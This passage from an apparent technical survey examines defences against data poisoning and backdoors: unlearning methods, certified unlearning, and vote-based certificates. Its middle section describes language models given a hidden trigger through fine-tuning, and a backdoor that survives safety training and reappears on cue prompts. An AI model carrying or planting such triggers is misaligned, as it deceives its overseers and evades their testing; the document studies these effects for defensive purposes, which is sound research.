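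Retraining did not improve accuracy on images with the trigger when the defender had found less than 80% of the poison. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain among 49,600, or about 0.2%, which was still enough to keep the backdoor. Fine-tuning all the layers on the remaining data did not work well either. Retraining is the ideal in ordinary unlearning because the deletion list is complete, but here the defender has found only some of the poison, so retraining on the remaining data trains the backdoor into the new model again.

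How well retraining worked depended on the type of poisoning. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the cat images and half the dog images. Retraining worked steadily better as the defender found more of the wrong labels. Correctly labelled images can counteract swapped labels on similar images, but no genuine image counteracts the link between the trigger and its label.

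A local defence would probably leave out most of the remaining 100 images when the query is ordinary, without having to identify them. But if the query contains the trigger, those images may be the closest records and make up an entire neighbourhood of 50.

One method did remove the backdoor when the defender had found only 10% of the poison. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no further training. It compares how important each weight is for the known poison with its importance for the training set as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter unusually much for the poison. If *F* and *S* are these two importances, SSD multiplies a weight by

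min(*λS*/*F*, 1) whenever *F* > *αS*,

where *α* determines which weights it changes and *λ* how much it shrinks them. With *α* = 10 and *λ* = 1, a weight with *F* = 50 and *S* = 2 shrinks to 4% of its former size.

Unidentified poison hardly affects this comparison, because it makes up a tiny share of the records used to calculate *S*. On CIFAR-10, however, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points and failed to undo the effect of swapping cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, while the effects of the label swap were spread over many.

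*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves on SSD in two ways. It changes the measure of importance so that unreliable estimates produce fewer extreme values, and therefore shrinks fewer useful weights by mistake. It also provides a way to choose the settings even when the amount of poison is unknown. The method shrinks the weights more aggressively until accuracy on the known poison, scored against its false labels, has fallen far enough, with a margin for undiscovered poison.

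The next table gives averages over tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. "Healed" means the model gave a triggered image its true label again.

| Method | Poison healed | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | not given |

The averages cover cases in which the defender had found anywhere from one poisoned record to all of them. Retraining's 40.7% therefore includes cases where the defender had found all the poison and retraining was bound to work, so retraining does worse than 40.7% when much of the poison is unknown.

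Neither SSD nor Potion can directly replace local fine-tuning, because both need at least one record that the defender knows to be false. Calculating *S* from a neighbourhood instead of the whole training set would also be risky. If 30 of the 50 neighbours are false, the weights that support the attack look important for *S* too, and the method may leave them unchanged. A more promising approach is to repair the global model with Potion as soon as an investigator finds one false record, and then fine-tune locally as before.

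SSD's success against this backdoor is also weak evidence that it works against subtler attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested SSD as one of eight methods, and it failed even with every poisoned record identified. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks.

### Unlearning without the records to forget

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes RELOAD, a method for organisations that have already deleted the records they want a model to forget. It is a poorer match than it looks for a defender who can't identify the poison, because the defender must still know which records to keep. It also needs the gradient of the loss on the full training set, saved at the end of training.

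If *D* is the full set, *R* the retained records and *L* the total loss, the gradient for the missing records is

∇*L*(*D*) − ∇*L*(*R*).

RELOAD takes one step in this direction to make the model worse on the missing records. It then resets the weights most closely tied to them and fine-tunes on the retained records.

At the end of successful training, the gradient on the full set is nearly zero, so the difference in the formula is approximately −∇*L*(*R*). A step that makes the model worse on the missing records is then almost the same as an ordinary training step on the retained ones. If the neighbourhood is *R*, the first step of local fine-tuning already "unlearns" every record outside it. But nearly all of those records are genuine, so the step does not specifically target the poison.

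One of the RELOAD experiments suggests that a step like this achieves little. Newatia and colleagues tried to make an image network forget the digit 8. After the first step, the network still gave 8 the highest probability for an image of an 8, and its answer changed only after the method reset the selected weights. They also report that RELOAD can correct a model when the defender has identified only 10% of the corrupted data, which makes it another candidate for repairing the global model.

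A defender who fine-tunes on similar records could also reset weights first. But if the retained set is only a neighbourhood, the method would select weights tied to all the records outside it, including the genuine ones. Resetting those weights would make local fine-tuning more like local retraining, and it would have the same shortage of data.

### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean examples strengthen poison, which the forgetting argument assumes cannot happen. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German.

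Clarke and colleagues then added lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never to the control prompts. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

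They found the same pattern in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The attacker added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The researchers tested whether the patch also made the network misread digits the attacker hadn't poisoned.

| Clean images added | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
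| 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Adding clean images of the poisoned digits, 0 to 4, made the backdoor spread to digits that had not been poisoned, while adding the same number of images of other digits did not. The trigger patch almost always worked on 0 to 4, with or without the added images.

The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show whether the task or the trigger causes the unusual behaviour, because the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger. The two-feature model shows how this could happen during local fine-tuning. Suppose half the neighbours are clean, with features (1, 0), and half are poisoned, with features (1, 1) and labels that are 6 too high. As before, poisoning has raised both weights by 3. With enough steps, fine-tuning changes these shifts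 from (3, 3) to (0, 6), which makes queries without the trigger safe but doubles the trigger's own effect.

Clarke and colleagues describe the process with a regression model. For *nₚ* poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trained model shows after the trigger is

1 / (1 + *c*/*nₚ* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀)).

Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. When *q* = 1 and the constants take their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples rises from 3% with no clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

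For a neighbourhood of 30 false records and 20 genuine ones, the same formula gives 1.4%, compared with 1.2% for the 30 false records alone. The constants are not estimates for any local defence, but the calculation suggests that a few dozen records are too few for this effect to plant a new backdoor. In the experiments with German answers, one model needed about 500 poisoned examples and the other a few thousand. The greater concern is that the global model has already trained on the poison together with many clean examples of the same task, because the effect is strongest under those conditions.

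These experiments trained models on clean and poisoned examples together, so they do not show that fine-tuning on clean neighbours strengthens an existing backdoor. Clarke and colleagues cite a study that followed an order closer to this defence, in which a model first learned to misbehave and was then trained further on helpful and harmless data. The misbehaviour disappeared on ordinary prompts but returned when prompts contained cues from the original training. A defender who tested only ordinary queries after local fine-tuning could therefore miss a backdoor.

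The optimiser also affected the results. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with plain gradient descent, the model never learned to answer Michael in German. In another experiment, on old-fashioned bird names, the model trained with plain gradient descent still learned the unwanted behaviour but did not link it to the trigger. Hardt and Sun used Adam, while RVD uses the original model's training procedure, so these two versions of local fine-tuning could give different results on the same mixture of neighbours.

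## Guarantees from certified unlearning

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that training on clean records can leave poison in place even when the defender knows every false record. Certified unlearning adds random noise during fine-tuning and gives a proven bound, rather than a test result, on how much the final model can depend on its starting weights. The same proof could apply to local fine-tuning, with the neighbourhood as the retain set, but only under narrow conditions and with a large loss of accuracy.

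### The definition

Let *A* be the original training algorithm, *U* the unlearning procedure, *D′* the full training set and *R* the retain set. Both *A* and *U* may be random. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *O* of possible models,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D′*)) ∈ *O*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*U*(*A*(*R*)) ∈ *O*] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, no outcome becomes much more or less likely because the original model had learned from the unwanted records. With ε = 1, a probability can grow by a factor of at most 2.72, plus the small allowance δ. Retraining from scratch on *R* achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0.

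Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) mainly use this version of the definition in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, rather than with a retrained model that hasn't. This certifies that the two models are hard to tell apart, but not that either performs well, as Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. A procedure that discarded the model and returned random weights would satisfy the definition.

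### Noisy fine-tuning

The survey *SoK* (2026) describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical way to obtain such guarantees for models with non-convex losses, which include neural networks. In the main method of Koloskova and colleagues, the defender first shortens the weight vector to length *C*₀ if it is longer. Each of *T* steps then has the form

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η(clip(*g*ₜ, *C*₁) + λ*w*ₜ) + noise,

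where *g*ₜ is the gradient on a batch of retained records, clip shortens it to length *C*₁ if necessary, η is the learning rate, and λ pulls the weights towards zero. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on every weight.

This hides the starting point because the noise can cover the gap between a run that starts from a poisoned model and one that starts from a clean model. After the first clipping, the two runs are at most 2*C*₀ apart. They use the same records, but their gradients can differ because their weights differ. Clipping the gradients limits the extra distance each step can add to 2η*C*₁. Without the pull towards zero, the gap after *T* steps is at most 2*C*₀ + 2η*C*₁*T*, while the noise in each direction has built up to σ√*T*. If the noise is large enough compared with the gap, the two distributions of possible models overlap almost completely. The proof makes this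 precise by using the noise at each step to cover part of the gap until none is left.

For λ = 0, the theorem says that (ε, δ)-unlearning holds if

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (*C*₀ + η*C*₁*T*)² / (ε²*T*),

provided ε is below 3 log(1/δ), where log is the natural logarithm. The table uses *C*₀ = *C*₁ = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Steps *T* | Noise per step (σ) | Accumulated noise (σ√*T*) |
|---|---|---|
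| 1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 112 |

Spreading the noise over 100 steps reduces the amount added at each step to a fifth, but the total still grows. With these values of ε and δ, the accumulated noise in each direction is about ten times the maximum combined length of the starting weights and all the gradient steps. Setting λ above zero shrinks the old weights and the old noise at every step, so the model loses both the influence of its starting point and what it had learned more quickly.

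The theorem holds for a loss of any shape and any original training algorithm, whereas earlier methods required convex or smooth losses. The noisy steps, however, must use plain stochastic gradient descent, because an optimiser such as Adam carries information from earlier steps. Hardt and Sun's version of local fine-tuning uses Adam, so it would need a different optimiser for these steps. Dolgova and Stich corrected an indexing error in the proof of the more detailed bound in the appendix, and anyone implementing that bound should use their version.

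### The cost in accuracy and computation

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small network of about 20,000 weights, deleting a random 10% of the images. They took fewer than 100 noisy steps and then fine-tuned on the retained images without noise or clipping. The table shows how many total passes over the data each method needed. "One dose of noise" means adding all the noise at once before normal fine-tuning.

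| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | One dose of noise | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

In the run they plot, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining within about one pass over the data. They conclude that the model still contained useful information, but their settings make this doubtful. Each noisy step also halved the existing weights, so 30 steps shrank the original weights about a billionfold. The method that adds noise only once also beat retraining, even though its noise was more than a thousand times as long as the clipped weight vector. Both methods seem to have started normal fine-tuning from nearly random weights. Their advantage over retraining may have come from the scale of those weights, or from using different settings for each computing budget.

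Dolgova and Stich give a general reason to doubt that certified unlearning can reliably produce a good model faster than retraining. The guarantee covers any two starting points, including random weights. With ε = 1, if noisy fine-tuning from the trained model misses a target accuracy 5% of the time, the same number of steps from random weights misses it at most about 14% of the time. So if the procedure were reliably faster than retraining, running it from random weights would be a faster way to retrain. They present this as a tension, not a strict impossibility, because slightly lower reliability might sometimes take far fewer steps.

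Larger networks lose more accuracy because the method adds noise to every weight. When Dolgova and Stich applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps. They reduced the damage by adding noise to one block of weights at a time and by replacing the worst-case distance 2*C*₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. In one test, they removed a class from CIFAR-10 and reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

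That estimate came from ten pairs of training runs, with and without a known kind of deletion. A defender who doesn't know which records are poisoned cannot run such pairs, and an attacker may choose records that move the weights unusually far. The defender also cannot fit the noise to the particular record being removed without knowing which record that is. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) develops that approach, but for noisy training it obtains a full certificate only for ridge regression, a linear model.

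Adding noise only to a small network on top of a frozen public encoder avoids much of the damage. Koloskova and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way in nine passes, about 10% faster than retraining the same small network. On CIFAR-100, reaching 60% took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the whole model because the encoder was not trained on the deleted records. If the defender had trained the encoder on the poisoned set, the certificate would cover only the layers above it.

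Another option is to train the global model with differential privacy, which adds noise throughout training so that no single record has much effect on the model. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this already satisfies certified unlearning. But the guarantee weakens with each additional record. If ε = 1 for one record, then ε = 100 for 100 false records, which makes the guarantee useless. With noisy fine-tuning, ε does not depend on the number of false records, because the proof allows any starting point within the clipping radius.

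### Using the neighbourhood as the retain set

Koloskova and colleagues did not study retrieved neighbourhoods, so applying their theorem to these neighbourhoods is an inference. The theorem allows gradients to come from only part of the retain set, so 50 records are enough, but it assumes that the runs from the poisoned and clean models compute their gradients on the same records.

Three conditions together ensure this:

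1. The attacker only inserts records.
2. None of the inserted records enters the neighbourhood.
3. The encoder, *k* and the other settings do not depend on the poison.

The *k* records nearest to the query in the poisoned set are then all genuine, so removing the false records elsewhere does not change which records are nearest. Both runs therefore train on the same *k* records, and the noise in fine-tuning hides which global model each run started from.

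Deletions can break this without adding a false record to the neighbourhood. Suppose genuine records lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the query, and *k* = 3. If the attacker deletes the record at distance 2, the search returns those at 1, 3 and 4. All three are genuine, but a defender with the clean set would have trained on those at 1, 2 and 3. Moving the record at distance 2 far away has the same effect as deleting it, while changing only its label leaves a false record in the neighbourhood. Deleting or altering records that were never near the query does less harm. As long as the altered versions also stay out of the neighbourhood, these changes affect only the starting model, and the noise hides that effect.

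In principle, the guarantee from the noisy steps alone would hold even if the two runs used different records, because the argument bounds every clipped gradient by *C*₁ whatever records produced it. But this works only because the noise prevents the model from learning much from the records. The accuracy comes from the normal fine-tuning afterwards, which preserves the guarantee only if both runs use the same records. Certificates that allow some poison in the neighbourhood need a different kind of argument.

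The defender also cannot tell when the conditions hold. Many neighbourhoods may contain no poison, but the defender does not know which ones. If the attacker has placed false records next to the target, the guarantee fails for the query under attack.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is relative to a clean global model after noisy fine-tuning on the same neighbours, not to a model retrained on all the genuine records. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) studies unlearning with substitute data when the true retain set is unavailable. The noise required grows with the statistical distance between the substitute data and the retain set. A neighbourhood is deliberately unlike the full dataset, so a guarantee relative to full retraining would probably require a lot of noise.

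The loss of accuracy is also harder to repair locally. Koloskova and colleagues had 45,000 retained images with which to restore the network's accuracy after adding noise, while a local defence has perhaps 50. By Dolgova and Stich's argument, noisy fine-tuning on those 50 records cannot reliably do much better than the same procedure started from random weights. A defender who accepts that level of accuracy could instead train a local model from scratch. Under the same conditions, its weights would not depend on the distant poison, which gives ε = 0 without added noise.

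### From models to predictions

A guarantee about models carries over to predictions, since *O* can be the set of models that give a particular label to the query. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for a model's average confidence in a class, using differential privacy. If a wrong label has probability *p* when noisy fine-tuning starts from a clean model, its probability from a poisoned one is at most

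exp(ε)*p* + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and *p* = 0.05, the bound is 2.718 × 0.05 + 0.00001, or about 0.136. The next table shows how quickly it weakens as ε grows.

| ε | Bound if *p* = 0.01 | Bound if *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.201 | none (above 1) |

A smaller ε requires more noise. In the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy was significantly lower at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1, while raising ε from 1 to 10 made little difference.

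These probabilities are taken over repeated runs with fresh noise and don't measure whether the clean model is right. If noisy fine-tuning from the clean model gives the wrong label 40% of the time, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. If it gives the wrong label every time, the guarantee still holds, but the prediction from the poisoned model will usually be wrong too. Adding noise to hide the starting point tends to raise *p*, so a defender can get a smaller ε but a weaker bound on errors.

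The defender also cannot measure *p*, because that would take a clean global model. But the definition's bound applies in both directions, so the defender can run noisy fine-tuning many times from the model at hand and count the predicted labels. If one label has a probability of at least 82%, all the others together have at most 18%. From a clean start they would have at most 2.718 × 0.18 + 0.00001, or about 49%, so the same label would still be the most likely. The conditions on the neighbourhood must hold, and the defender needs enough runs to be confident that the label's probability is at least 82%. Even 100 runs per query would multiply the computation by 100.

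Over many queries, the bounds on individual errors add up. If each of 1,000 queries has *p* = 0.05, the average number of wrong labels is 50 from a clean start and at most about 136 from a poisoned one. With fresh noise for every query and a reset after each one, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten queries is 40% from a clean start and at most 77% from a poisoned one.

To cover any statement about all ten answers together, the standard rule from differential privacy is to add the values of ε and of δ. That gives ε = 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000, so the combined guarantee is informative only for events that are extremely rare from a clean start. For a total of ε = 1 under this rule, a defender would have to use ε = 0.1 for each query, which requires more noise.

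### Poisoning attacks on the cost of unlearning

An attacker can also use poisoned records to make unlearning slow. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked a certified method for linear models that handles most deletion requests with a quick approximate update. The method tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound exceeds what the noise can hide, the method retrains from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as an update.

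The attacker controls some users, slightly alters their training records, and later asks the organisation to delete those records. The attacker chooses the alterations to make the error limit rise as fast as possible. The table shows how many deletions the method handled on average before it had to retrain.

| Dataset | Unaltered records | Altered records |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 |
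| MNIST, only 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Human activity, sensor data | 42.2 | 8.95 |

If retraining takes 1,000 times as much compute as an update, the attack on the 3s and 8s raises the average compute per deletion from about 8.5 times that of an update to 110 times. Test accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy checks would not reveal the attack. With one choice of settings, every poisoned deletion triggered retraining immediately. The attacker also did not need the real training data. On the full set of digits, records designed with similar data reduced the retraining interval to 19.0 deletions, compared with 18.5 for records designed with the real data.

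*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes another attack, which causes errors rather than delays. Attackers add camouflage records that mask the effect of their poison until unlearning, after which the model misclassifies the target. Local retraining might expose a target in a similar way if the search returned the poison but not the camouflage. Nobody seems to have tested this on a local defence.

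The slow-down attack does not directly apply to noisy fine-tuning, because the defender fixes the number of steps in advance and poisoned records cannot increase it. Marchant and colleagues make this point about earlier methods with a fixed number of steps, but warn that the attack might instead prevent proper erasure or leave the model in an unpredictable state. A local defence that trained until its error on the neighbourhood fell below a threshold would be vulnerable to the slow-down attack, because contradictory false labels could keep that error high.

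With a fixed number of steps, the defender must also do the full computation for every query, including the many that no attacker has targeted. Because each query triggers a training run, an attacker may be able to exhaust the defender's computing budget without any poison, by sending many ordinary-looking queries.

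## Guarantees for individual predictions

The guarantees from added noise hold only if no poison enters the neighbourhood. A certificate can allow for some poison in the neighbourhood by proving that a limited number of false records cannot change the prediction. The proof is simplest when the prediction is a plain vote among the neighbours, but counting replaced records in a similar way also gives bounds for models trained on the neighbours.

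### Counting votes

In nearest-neighbour voting, each of the *k* retrieved records votes for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins. Suppose *k* = 51 and the vote is 40 to 11. At worst, a poisoned record replaces a neighbour that voted for the winner and votes for the other label. After 14 replacements the vote is 26 to 25, so the prediction doesn't change. A fifteenth makes it 25 to 26, and the prediction can flip.

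Jia and colleagues prove the general rule. If the two leading labels have *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ votes, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of poisoned records is at most

⌈(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the difference is even and ties go to the leading label, the limit is one higher. The rule covers deletions and alterations as well as insertions. When an attacker deletes a neighbour, for example, the next nearest record takes its place, so only one vote changes.

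The defender has only the poisoned set, but can still apply the rule to it, because the attacker's changes could be reversed with the same number of changes. A vote of 40 to 11 in the poisoned set therefore guarantees that the clean set would have given the same label, provided the attacker made no more than 14 changes.

For this proof to hold, the distance measure and *k* must not depend on the poisoned data. If false records influenced the encoder, a single one could rearrange the whole neighbourhood and change many votes. Jia and colleagues used hand-designed image features in their main experiments because an attacker might have poisoned a pre-trained encoder. In a separate test, using CLIP, which they assumed was clean, raised certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that a method both classifies correctly and certifies) on CIFAR-10 by 43% when the attacker could poison 500 records.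 The rule for breaking ties between equally distant records must also be fixed, since random choices could change the neighbourhood even without an attack.

The experiments used *k* = 5,000, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. Smaller neighbourhoods gave better accuracy without an attack, but their certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned records grew. Counting 5,000 votes is easy, but training a model on 5,000 records for every query would take a lot of computation.

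The defender can also use every record within a fixed distance of the query. An inserted record then adds a vote without removing another. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows that this roughly doubles the limit when insertions and deletions count separately. With 40 votes to 11 inside the radius, the prediction withstands 28 insertions, which make the vote 40 to 39.

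A fixed radius also makes it easier to certify several queries together. Suppose an attacker who can poison three records could flip either of two correct predictions, but not both. If each prediction is certified separately, neither can be guaranteed, so certified accuracy is zero. Joint analysis guarantees that at least one stays correct, so certified accuracy is 50%. On MNIST, with 1,000 poisoned records, joint analysis raised certified accuracy by 15.1%. It suits local defences because poisoned records near one query do not affect a query far away.

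Votes can also certify inputs that carry a backdoor trigger. The certificate then means that poisoning has not changed the answer for the input with its trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects against the backdoor only if the trigger would not have fooled a model trained on clean data. For example, a patch large enough to hide the object in a photograph could still cause a mistake.

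### Poisoning through the choice of *k*

As with local retraining, false records far from the query can change a vote by changing the *k* that the defender picks through cross-validation. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call this "indirect influence", as opposed to the direct influence of a false record among the neighbours. Suppose the five nearest records, in order, have the labels star, star, triangle, triangle and triangle. The prediction is star with *k* = 3 and triangle with *k* = 5. A distant false record that changes the best *k* from 3 to 5 therefore changes the prediction, although all five neighbours are genuine.

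Li and colleagues call Jia and colleagues' approach unsound for this reason. Their criticism applies to a system that tunes *k* on the poisoned data, but the theorem is still correct when the attacker cannot influence *k*.

Their own method includes the tuning of *k*. It checks whether removing up to *n* records from the training set, choosing *k* again and repeating the vote could change the label. If no removal can, the method certifies the prediction. If it finds one that does, it reports the prediction as not robust. The table compares this method with counting votes alone.

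| Dataset (original training records) | Poisoned records allowed | Certified by counting votes | Certified with tuning included | Shown not to be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (135) | 3 | 0% | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Digits (1,617) | 16 | 0% | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| Human activity (9,784) | 97 | 0% | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letter (18,999) | 190 | 0% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| MNIST (60,000) | 180 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 23.0% |
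| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 150 | 10.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% |

The method certifies more predictions even though it considers an extra route of attack, probably because it assumes an attacker who only inserts records. The clean set is then the poisoned set with some records removed, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check. Suppose *k* is fixed at 5 and the attacker may have inserted 16 records. A unanimous vote of five withstands only two arbitrary changes. But if the 21 nearest records all have the same label, removing any 16 of them leaves five that agree, so the prediction is safe.

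The last column gives the share of predictions that would change if some set of up to *n* records were removed, whether or not those records are false, so it is not a count of successful attacks. The figures also do not separate direct from indirect influence, so they do not show how often poisoning works through *k*. For plain voting, Li and colleagues' method is an alternative to fixing *k* in advance, but it averaged about nine minutes per query on CIFAR-10.

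### How far poisoned neighbours can move a retrained model

Local retraining uses the same neighbourhood as the vote, so *e* poisoned records can replace at most *e* of the *k* records it trains on. There is a simple limit on how much those replacements can change the fitted model when it is a regularised linear model, but not when it is a deep network.

Suppose the defender minimises

*F*(*w*) = (1/*k*) Σ ℓᵢ(*w*) + (*r*/2)‖*w*‖²,

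where ℓᵢ is the loss on neighbour *i* and *r* sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, and its gradient is never longer than *L*. Let *w* be the solution for the clean neighbourhood and *w*′ the solution after *e* replacements.

1. At *w*, the gradient of the clean objective is zero.
2. Each replacement removes one gradient of length at most *L* and adds another. At *w*, the gradient of the new objective is therefore at most 2*Le*/*k*.
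3. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex: it curves upwards by at least *r* in every direction. If the gradient at a point has length *g*, the minimum is then at most *g*/*r* away.

Together these steps give

‖*w* − *w*′‖ ≤ 2*Le*/(*rk*).

With *L* = 1, *r* = 0.1, *k* = 500 and *e* = 5, the weights move by at most 10/50 = 0.2. If the query's feature vector has length at most 1, its score *w*·*x* also moves by at most 0.2. When the sign of the score decides between two classes, the prediction is certified if the score is above 0.2 or below −0.2.

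Logistic regression satisfies these conditions if every feature vector has length at most 1, which the defender can ensure by rescaling the encoder's output. Squared error does not, because its gradient grows with the error. A single record with the label −1,000 could move the fit a long way, so the defender would have to clip the gradients or limit the range of the labels.

With the same *r*, training on the whole dataset of 100,000 records limits the effect of five poisoned records on the score to at most 0.001. Training only on similar records makes this worst-case guarantee 200 times weaker, because each record has a larger share of the average. Part of the difference comes from keeping *r* the same. A defender training on all 100,000 records would probably use a weaker penalty, and with *r* = 0.0005 the bound for the whole dataset would also be 0.2.

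The worst case may be rare. If the five false records are scattered at random, there is a 97.5% chance that none of them is among the 500 neighbours, in which case retraining removes their effect completely. But the defender cannot tell whether this has happened, so the certificate has to hold even if all five are among the neighbours.

The bound is also conservative, because it uses only the length of each gradient, not its direction. Suppose all 500 neighbours lie at the query, with feature vectors of length 1, and share a label. Logistic regression with *r* = 0.1 then gives a score of about 1.63, which the bound certifies against 40 replacements. A vote among the same records withstands 249 replacements, so a defender who mainly wants a certificate may do better to use a vote than to train a model on the records.

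A certificate guarantees that a prediction is safe against a certain number of poisoned records, but the true limit may be much higher. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives a procedure for finding an upper bound on the robustness of a single prediction. Its example is a loan applicant who poisons the training data to get a loan approved. If the upper bound is close to the certified number, the defender knows roughly how many poisoned records the prediction can withstand.

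### Adding a poisoned starting point

Local fine-tuning needs an extra term, because poisoning may have moved the global model before the defender retrieves anything. Let *D* be the largest possible distance between the poisoned global weights and the clean ones. Suppose the defender takes *T* gradient steps of size *s* on the objective *F*, using all *k* neighbours in each step. A step multiplies the distance between the clean and poisoned runs by at most 1 − *sr*, and the replaced neighbours add at most 2*sLe*/*k*. After *T* steps, the distance is therefore at most

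(1 − *sr*)ᵀ*D* + 2*Le*/(*rk*).

With *sr* = 0.01, *T* = 500 and *D* = 10, the first term is about 0.066. Adding the earlier 0.2 gives a total of about 0.27. The next table uses a slightly tighter version, in which the second term grows from zero to 0.2 during training.

| Steps | Limit on the shift if *D* = 10 | Limit on the shift if *D* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 3.79 | 0.13 |
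| 250 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The defender has to justify the value of *D*. One way is to shorten the global weight vector to length 5 before fine-tuning, which guarantees that two possible starting points are at most 10 apart. If the global model is a linear model with the earlier settings, *D* is only 0.001. Each step of fine-tuning then makes the guarantee worse, and the defender would be better off predicting with the global model. Fine-tuning improves the guarantee only when the limit on the global model's shift is larger than the limit on the damage from poisoned neighbours.

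The formula requires a strongly convex objective, with curvature of at least *r* everywhere, and a step size no larger than 2/(*r* + *M*), where *M* is the largest curvature. With larger steps, the runs can overshoot and move apart. For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, *M* is at most 0.25 + *r*, so when *r* = 0.1, any step size up to 4.4 meets the condition. The example uses a step size of 0.1 and takes 500 steps, but a step size of 1 would shrink the first term just as much in 48.

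Deep networks do not meet the first condition. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged but gives a different point in weight space, so a network can have many equally good solutions. A strongly convex objective has exactly one. Clean and poisoned starting points may lead to different solutions, however long the defender trains. The distance between the two runs' weights can also grow during training. In a direction where the loss has curvature −0.1, each step with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance by 1.01, and 500 steps multiply it by about 145.

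A strong enough penalty would make the objective convex, but it would also push the weights so close to zero that the network might learn very little. The practical way to meet the conditions is to freeze an encoder trained on clean outside data and fine-tune only a linear last layer. The guarantee then covers the whole model, as with certified unlearning.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

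A different kind of vote works with any model, including a deep network. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA, 2020) splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. A hash function, a fixed calculation on a record's contents, assigns each record to a part, so adding one record cannot move any other record to a different part.

An inserted or deleted record affects one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If 51 models vote 40 to 11, the prediction withstands 14 insertions or deletions, just as it does with 51 neighbours. An alteration counts as a deletion plus an insertion and may affect two parts, so the same vote withstands only seven alterations. In the original experiments, DPA certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is higher because digits are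 easy to learn from a few examples, so the defender can use many more parts.

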